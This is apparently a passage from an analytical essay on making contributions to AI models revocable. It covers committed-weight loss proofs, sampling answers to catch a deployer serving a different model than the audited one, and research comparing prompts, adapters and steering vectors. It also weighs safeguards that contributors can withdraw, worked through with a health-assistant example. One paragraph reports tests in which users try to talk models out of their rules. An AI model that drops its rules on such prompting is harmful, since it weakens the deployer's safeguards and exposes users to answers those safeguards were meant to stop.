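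Liang and colleagues prove a model's loss on test texts instead. The deployer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which works like a fingerprint. The auditor then chooses the texts, and the deployer proves the committed model's loss on them without revealing the weights. Because the deployer commits before it sees the texts, it can't adjust the model to suit them. Proving the model's main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds with 13 billion. The auditor could check each proof in less than half a second.

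An auditor could use this to run a membership test on a secret model. The proof would guarantee that the loss is correct but reveal nothing about the model's training data. The deployer could also commit to a second model and present it as the retraining reference, but the auditor would have to trust that the deployer had trained it without Ana's contribution.

### Is the audited model the one in use?

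A deployer could pass an audit with one model and serve another to the public. Zhou and colleagues state that their method doesn't cover this problem, and a proof of unlearning doesn't solve it either.

Liang and colleagues describe other systems that prove a committed model produced a particular answer. If that proof uses the same commitment as the audit, the user knows her answer came from the audited model. Proving every answer would take a lot of computation, but a random sample might be enough. Suppose a deployer secretly uses a different model for 1% of its answers. The chance that 300 randomly chosen answers include none of them is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the sample would expose the deployer about 95% of the time. This works only if the deployer doesn't know in advance which answers the auditor will choose.

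Another option is secure hardware, which can sign a record of the program it ran. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest it as an alternative to cryptographic proofs, both for unlearning and for showing which model gave an answer. The contributor then has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Eisenhofer and colleagues also mention that attacks can extract information from such hardware, that its memory is limited, and that it is difficult to use for work that runs on GPUs.

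For values, the commitment should cover the adapters, the steering vectors and their strengths, the system prompt and the retrieval store, as well as the weights. Otherwise a deployer could prove that it had removed Ana's adapter and still have her principle in the system prompt.

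## What revocability costs in safety and performance

Prompts, adapters and steering vectors are much easier to withdraw than anything a deployer trains into shared weights, but they may work less well. People will also withdraw some contributions that protect users.

### How well the removable methods work

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, used published research to rate ways of adapting a language model on eight criteria. A plus means studies commonly demonstrate the quality, a minus means they commonly report a weakness, and a zero means the evidence is mixed or thin.

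| Criterion | Full fine-tuning | Prompting | LoRA | Steering (average differences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | + | 0 | + | + |
| Generalisation | + | 0 | + | 0 |
| Leaving other behaviour alone | − | 0 | 0 | + |
| Low compute | − | + | + | + |
| Little data needed | − | + | 0 | + |
| Combining several changes | − | + | + | 0 |
| Ease of use | − | + | − | 0 |
| Reversibility | − | + | + | + |

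Ostermann and colleagues rate LoRA at least as high as full fine-tuning on every criterion, so by these ratings a deployer would lose nothing by choosing it. However, they call the ratings "indicative rather than definitive", and a plus doesn't show the size of an advantage. They say researchers rarely test reversibility because the answer is often trivial, since fine-tuning is hard to reverse and methods that leave the weights alone are easy to reverse. They cite no test for their claim that LoRA's changes are fully reversible, although merging an adapter or training something else alongside it can leave effects behind.

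Measured comparisons give a better idea of how much is lost. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could be made to work a given concept into their answers to ordinary requests, using 500 concepts with 144 training examples each. A judge model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points separately for including the concept, doing what the user asked and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, or zero if any of them was zero. For example, an answer with 2, 1 and 1 points scores 3/(1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2.

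Four months later, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced RePS, a better way to train steering vectors, in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. RePS uses pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without. It trains the vector so that adding it favours the answer with the concept, and cancelling the activations along it favours the answer without.

| Method | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Gemma 27B |
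|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.55 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
| LoRA, ordinary training | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| LoRA, RePS training | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Steering vector, average difference | 0.24 | 0.24 | not tested |
| Steering vector, RePS training | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.27 |

The 27B tests used fewer concepts and longer answers, so only scores within a column are comparable. In the two larger models, the prompt did best by a wide margin, although it is the easiest of these methods to withdraw. Full fine-tuning is the hardest to withdraw, and it beat ordinary LoRA by only 0.04. Even that lead is uncertain, because the researchers had the resources to test full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts and the smallest model.

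Later work has mostly confirmed that prompting outperforms steering. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports that steering methods still struggle to outperform prompting. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), steering changed behaviour more than a simple prompt did, but accuracy was lower than with the prompt, by 19.9 percentage points on a model with 8 billion weights and 13.5 points on one with 70 billion. Jørgensen and Hansen partly defend steering in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). Vectors from sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into many separate features, had scored low on AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen brought these vectors close to LoRA's score by using labelled examples to choose the features.

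### When an adapter matches full fine-tuning

A contributor who wants her examples trained into a model, not just quoted in a prompt, needs to know whether an adapter can learn them as well as full fine-tuning, which updates all the model's weights. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports experiments on Llama and Qwen models using LoRA adapters with ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets if the researchers attached adapters to all the layers and used a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. It learned less efficiently when the dataset was too large for the adapter to store, and in some cases when the training batches were large.

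In reinforcement learning, where a model tries answers and learns from a score for each, even a rank-1 adapter was enough. The researchers explain this by counting information. Their maths training used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. If every attempt supplies one bit, the model has 320,000 bits to learn, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about 3 million weights. By the same reasoning, 5,000 people's choices between two answers carry at most 5,000 bits. The medical association's several thousand refusals would also be a small dataset, so an adapter should have ample capacity for them. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to repeating the experiments, LoRA uses about 67% of the compute that full fine-tuning does.

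*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest comparison on a safety task. The researchers trained models with 400 million weights to label prompts as safe or unsafe. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning reached 84.6% accuracy and LoRA 82.6%, averaged over 15 runs each. When the researchers chose both learning rates with the same search, full fine-tuning reached 84.1% and LoRA 84.4%, a difference well within the two-point margin they had set in advance. Earlier studies may therefore have found LoRA slightly worse because they used a poorly chosen learning rate. The researchers ran this search for only one of their two model designs.

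### Comparisons that use values

AxBench's concepts are a poor stand-in for values. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that they come from descriptions of autoencoder features rather than definitions of behaviour. One concept is "terms related to apple trees", which a model can mention in any answer, whereas candour requires it to judge what a particular person needs to hear.

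In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used 152 value profiles from a survey of 959 Americans to test whether a Llama model's advice on dilemmas reflected each person's priorities. For each dilemma, their system chose the two relevant values that mattered most to the person. It then named them in the prompt, added a steering vector for each, loaded an adapter for each, or combined the prompt with the vectors or the adapters. Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured the match by rank correlation, which is 1 if the advice orders the relevant values exactly as the person does and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

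| Method | Match with the person's values | Logic of the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Steering vectors | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Steering vectors and prompt | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| LoRA adapters and prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Prompts, vectors and adapters worked about equally well alone. Combinations worked better but made the advice less logical. That loss may be smaller than it looks, because a model gave the logic scores, whereas people rated the last combination 3.88. When people also judged which values the advice expressed, naming a value in the prompt raised its rating only slightly, from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale.

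In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) found a much larger gap between adapters and steering. They tried to weaken one value at a time in three models and measured how far the models' verdicts on personal conflicts from Reddit moved in the expected direction. Adapters trained on answers to value surveys scored 5.1, 10.6 and 18.5 on this measure, where zero means no movement. Steering vectors scored between −0.8 and 1.2. The two studies may disagree because Poole and Jahanbakhsh made their vectors from replies to the kind of dilemma they tested, whereas Nie and colleagues made theirs from survey statements.

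Neither study trained the same values into all of a model's weights, so neither shows what a deployer gives up by avoiding that. Neither removed a value afterwards to see what remained. A useful experiment would put one contribution into a prompt, an adapter, a vector and the shared weights, measure its strength in each, withdraw it, and compare every result with a model retrained without it. For knowledge, FlexOlmo scored 3.7 points lower than joint training on the same data, which gives some idea of how much performance is lost by keeping contributions separate. For values, the available figures suggest that a single contribution loses little or nothing in a removable form. The loss probably grows when a deployer has to combine many contributions, since Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that opposed values may partly cancel or interact.

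### Safeguards that somebody can take back

Suppose 20 outside groups have each supplied a safeguard, and each has a 5% chance of withdrawing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 safeguards remain after a year is 0.95^20, or about 36%. In most years, then, the deployer will lose at least one safeguard, and it can't know in advance which.

If a contributor can remove a safeguard, the deployer has to know how the model behaves without it, which means repeating the safety tests with that safeguard switched off. With 20 safeguards, this takes 20 extra rounds of testing, and testing with each pair switched off takes another 190. If the model is unacceptably dangerous in any of these tests, the deployer is relying on safeguards it has no right to keep.

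Ease of removal also seems to conflict with durability. Developers want safeguards that are hard to strip out, and a safeguard stored in its own file is very easy to strip out. But a contributor's right to revoke needn't give anyone else the power to do so. The contributor could request removal, and only an authorised deployer could carry it out. Whether this restriction works depends on who holds the weights.

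Storing values in a separate adapter works fairly well for a hosted model, because users can only send text to the deployer's computers and can't unload the adapter. An intruder who could unload it could probably also replace the whole model, so keeping the adapter separate adds little to that risk. Accidents are a bigger concern, because a mistake in a settings file can leave an adapter out. The deployer can make the system refuse to answer unless every required adapter is loaded, and have two people approve any change to the list of required adapters.

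A safeguard can also be easy for the deployer to withdraw and still hard for users to override. In the tests of RePS, Wu and colleagues told models to follow 20 simple rules about their answers, then had users try to talk the models out of them. The deployer can withdraw a steering vector as easily as a system prompt, but on the 27B model the vector scored 0.73 out of 2 for keeping to the rules and the prompt scored only 0.28. On the 2B model the scores were much closer, at 0.81 and 0.77, probably because larger models are better at following instructions, including a user's instruction to ignore earlier ones. Prompts did better when no user was trying to override the rules. The result for the larger model is encouraging, though the rules were not about dangerous subjects.

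Rules about who may withdraw a contribution have little effect once the deployer has released the weights. Anyone who downloads the files has the same control over their copy that the deployer has over a hosted model, and can leave out a separate safeguard by not loading it. They can do this without the contributor's consent, and she can't remove the safeguard from their copies.

Training a safeguard into the released weights makes it harder to leave out, although anyone who holds the weights can still change them. It also means that the contributor can no longer realistically revoke it. A deployer planning a release should ask contributors to give safeguards permanently, and should use revocable contributions only for things the released model can safely do without.

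### Safeguards tuned around a contribution

Withdrawing a safeguard can also make the deployer's later corrections harmful. Suppose the medical association's refusals make a model too cautious, so the deployer trains it further to be less cautious. If the association then withdraws its refusals, the effect of that later training remains and leaves the model less cautious than it should be. The same problem arose with Ben's adapter once Ana's was gone.

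A filter that checks answers before users see them can fail in another way. Suppose 1,000 risky medical questions arrive each day, the model declines 95% of them, and the filter blocks 80% of the 50 answers the model gives. Ten answers get through. Without the association's refusals, the model declines only 55%, so the filter checks 450 answers and, if it still blocks 80%, lets 90 through. The number could be higher, because the deployer tuned the filter on the few answers that used to reach it, and it may do worse on the kinds that the model used to decline.

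Sweeney's experiment with planted secrets showed that carelessly removing something a model learned early can ruin refusals it learned later. Even after a perfect removal, filters and corrections can misfire because the deployer chose their settings for the system as it was before. The deployer should therefore include these settings in its records of what was active during training, so that it can check each one when it withdraws a contribution.

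### Three contributors to a health assistant

Suppose three groups contribute to a health assistant. A medical association supplies refusals for questions about changing the dose of a prescribed drug. A patients' group supplies the principle that people should get full answers about their own treatment. A hospital supplies an instruction to ask, after declining such a question, whether the person has already taken too much and, if so, to send them to emergency care.

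The assistant gets 10,000 questions about doses each day, and answering 200 of them would be dangerous. With the association's refusals, the model answers 4 of the 200. Without them, it follows the patients' group's principle and answers 60. The hospital's instruction applies only after a refusal, so the model also doesn't ask the people it answers whether they have already taken too much.

The association now withdraws its refusals. The deployer needs 14 days to write and test replacements, and once they are in place the model will give 6 dangerous answers a day. The deployer could also have prepared a floor, meaning a minimum set of refusals that no contributor can withdraw. With the floor alone, the model gives 20 dangerous answers a day.

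| Rule | Days the association waits | Dangerous answers in the first 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal | 0 | 14 × 60 + 16 × 6 = 936 |
| Removal after the replacement passes its tests | 14 | 14 × 4 + 16 × 6 = 152 |
| Immediate removal, with a floor | 0 | 14 × 20 + 16 × 6 = 376 |
| Removal after at most 7 days, with a floor | 7 | 7 × 4 + 7 × 20 + 16 × 6 = 264 |

Waiting for the replacement gives the fewest dangerous answers, but only because the example assumes that the old refusals are good. The association might be withdrawing them because new research shows that patients on a certain drug should lower their dose at once, in which case every day of delay does harm. The deployer also runs the tests, so without a deadline it could keep the refusals indefinitely by never declaring the replacement ready. The last rule prevents this by guaranteeing a removal date, and the floor limits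 the damage if the replacement is late.

The deployer has to build the floor without the association's questions, because copying them would keep the association's contribution in use as part of the floor. It also has to test the floor with the association's refusals switched off, or it will measure their effect instead of the floor's. The floor gives the deployer influence that no contributor can challenge by leaving, so it should be short and public, and should cover only serious harm.

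A test drawn from the replacement's own training data might not reveal how often it wrongly flags harmless questions. On test prompts similar to their training data, nearly all of Alderete and colleagues' small trained classifiers beat a prompted model with 8 billion weights that had not been trained for the task. But on harmless prompts that looked harmful, the classifiers wrongly flagged 27% to 66%, and the larger model only 2% to 3%. Questions about doses often look harmful. If a replacement wrongly flagged 27% of the 9,800 harmless ones, it would turn away 2,646 people a day. The deployer should therefore also test the replacement on harmless questions from other sources.

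### Who may revoke, and when

The health assistant example suggests that different contributions need different rules. A contributor should be able to withdraw a preference about tone or emphasis at once, because doing so isn't dangerous. Withdrawing a safeguard needs a notice period with a fixed end, and a faster route for a contributor who can show that the safeguard itself is causing harm. The floor stays in place whichever contributions are withdrawn.

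Notice periods are easier to arrange with organisations than with individuals, because the association's contract can set the period. When a person asks for the erasure of her personal data, Article 12(3) of the GDPR requires the deployer to tell her within a month what it has done, or within three months for complex requests. Poole and Jahanbakhsh regard informed, revocable consent as a precondition for using anyone's value profile responsibly. A deployer should therefore avoid making a safeguard depend on one person's data.

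The contract should also name the people who can withdraw a contribution on an organisation's behalf. Otherwise, the organisation's president could ask the deployer to remove the contribution while its ethics committee asks the deployer to wait.

### Withdrawal as leverage

Contributors can also use the right to leave as a bargaining tool. The medical association dislikes the patients' group's principle, and could threaten to withdraw its refusals unless the deployer drops that principle. The strength of the threat depends on how much harm the withdrawal would do. Under immediate removal with no floor, it would add 56 dangerous answers a day. With a floor it would add 16, and with a tested replacement ready it would add 2. The measures that protect users from a sudden withdrawal therefore also protect the other contributors from pressure. The association would lose its influence over the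 model by leaving, so the deployer needn't believe every threat.

Withdrawing a contribution can break the systems that depend on it. In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu removed more than 250 packages from npm, a public store of JavaScript code, after npm gave the name of one of them to the company Kik. Many projects suddenly stopped building because they depended on another of the packages, the 11-line left-pad. npm restored left-pad within hours, then changed its rules so that authors could remove a version on their own only in the first 24 hours after publishing it.

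Individual voters have less leverage, but they can act together. In the earlier example, where a principle needed 60 votes and got 62, any three supporters could have removed it by withdrawing together, and could have asked for something in return for staying. Collective Constitutional AI has a fixed number of places, so someone who voted for both the lowest-ranked statement that got in and the next one down could withdraw her vote for the first to help the second replace it. A deployer can prevent this by letting people withdraw only all their votes at once.

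The case for a right to leave is that more people may contribute if they have one. Suppose a hospital thinks there is an 80% chance that contributing will benefit it by 10, and a 20% chance that the deployer will misuse its guidance, causing it a loss of 50. The expected value is 8 − 10 = −2, so it declines. If it could leave early enough to limit the loss to 20, the expected value would be 8 − 4 = 4, and it would join. But leaving may not limit the loss if the guidance has already spread into other models and public text.

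The same right to withdraw can deter other people. The patients' group might contribute its principle of full answers only because the association's refusals keep that principle from doing harm, and might stay away if the association could suddenly withdraw. Revocability also isn't always needed to attract contributors. Wikipedia attracts plenty of text even though its contributors license their work irrevocably. A deployer could measure the effect by inviting similar groups on randomly assigned terms and comparing how many join, what they contribute and how many later leave.
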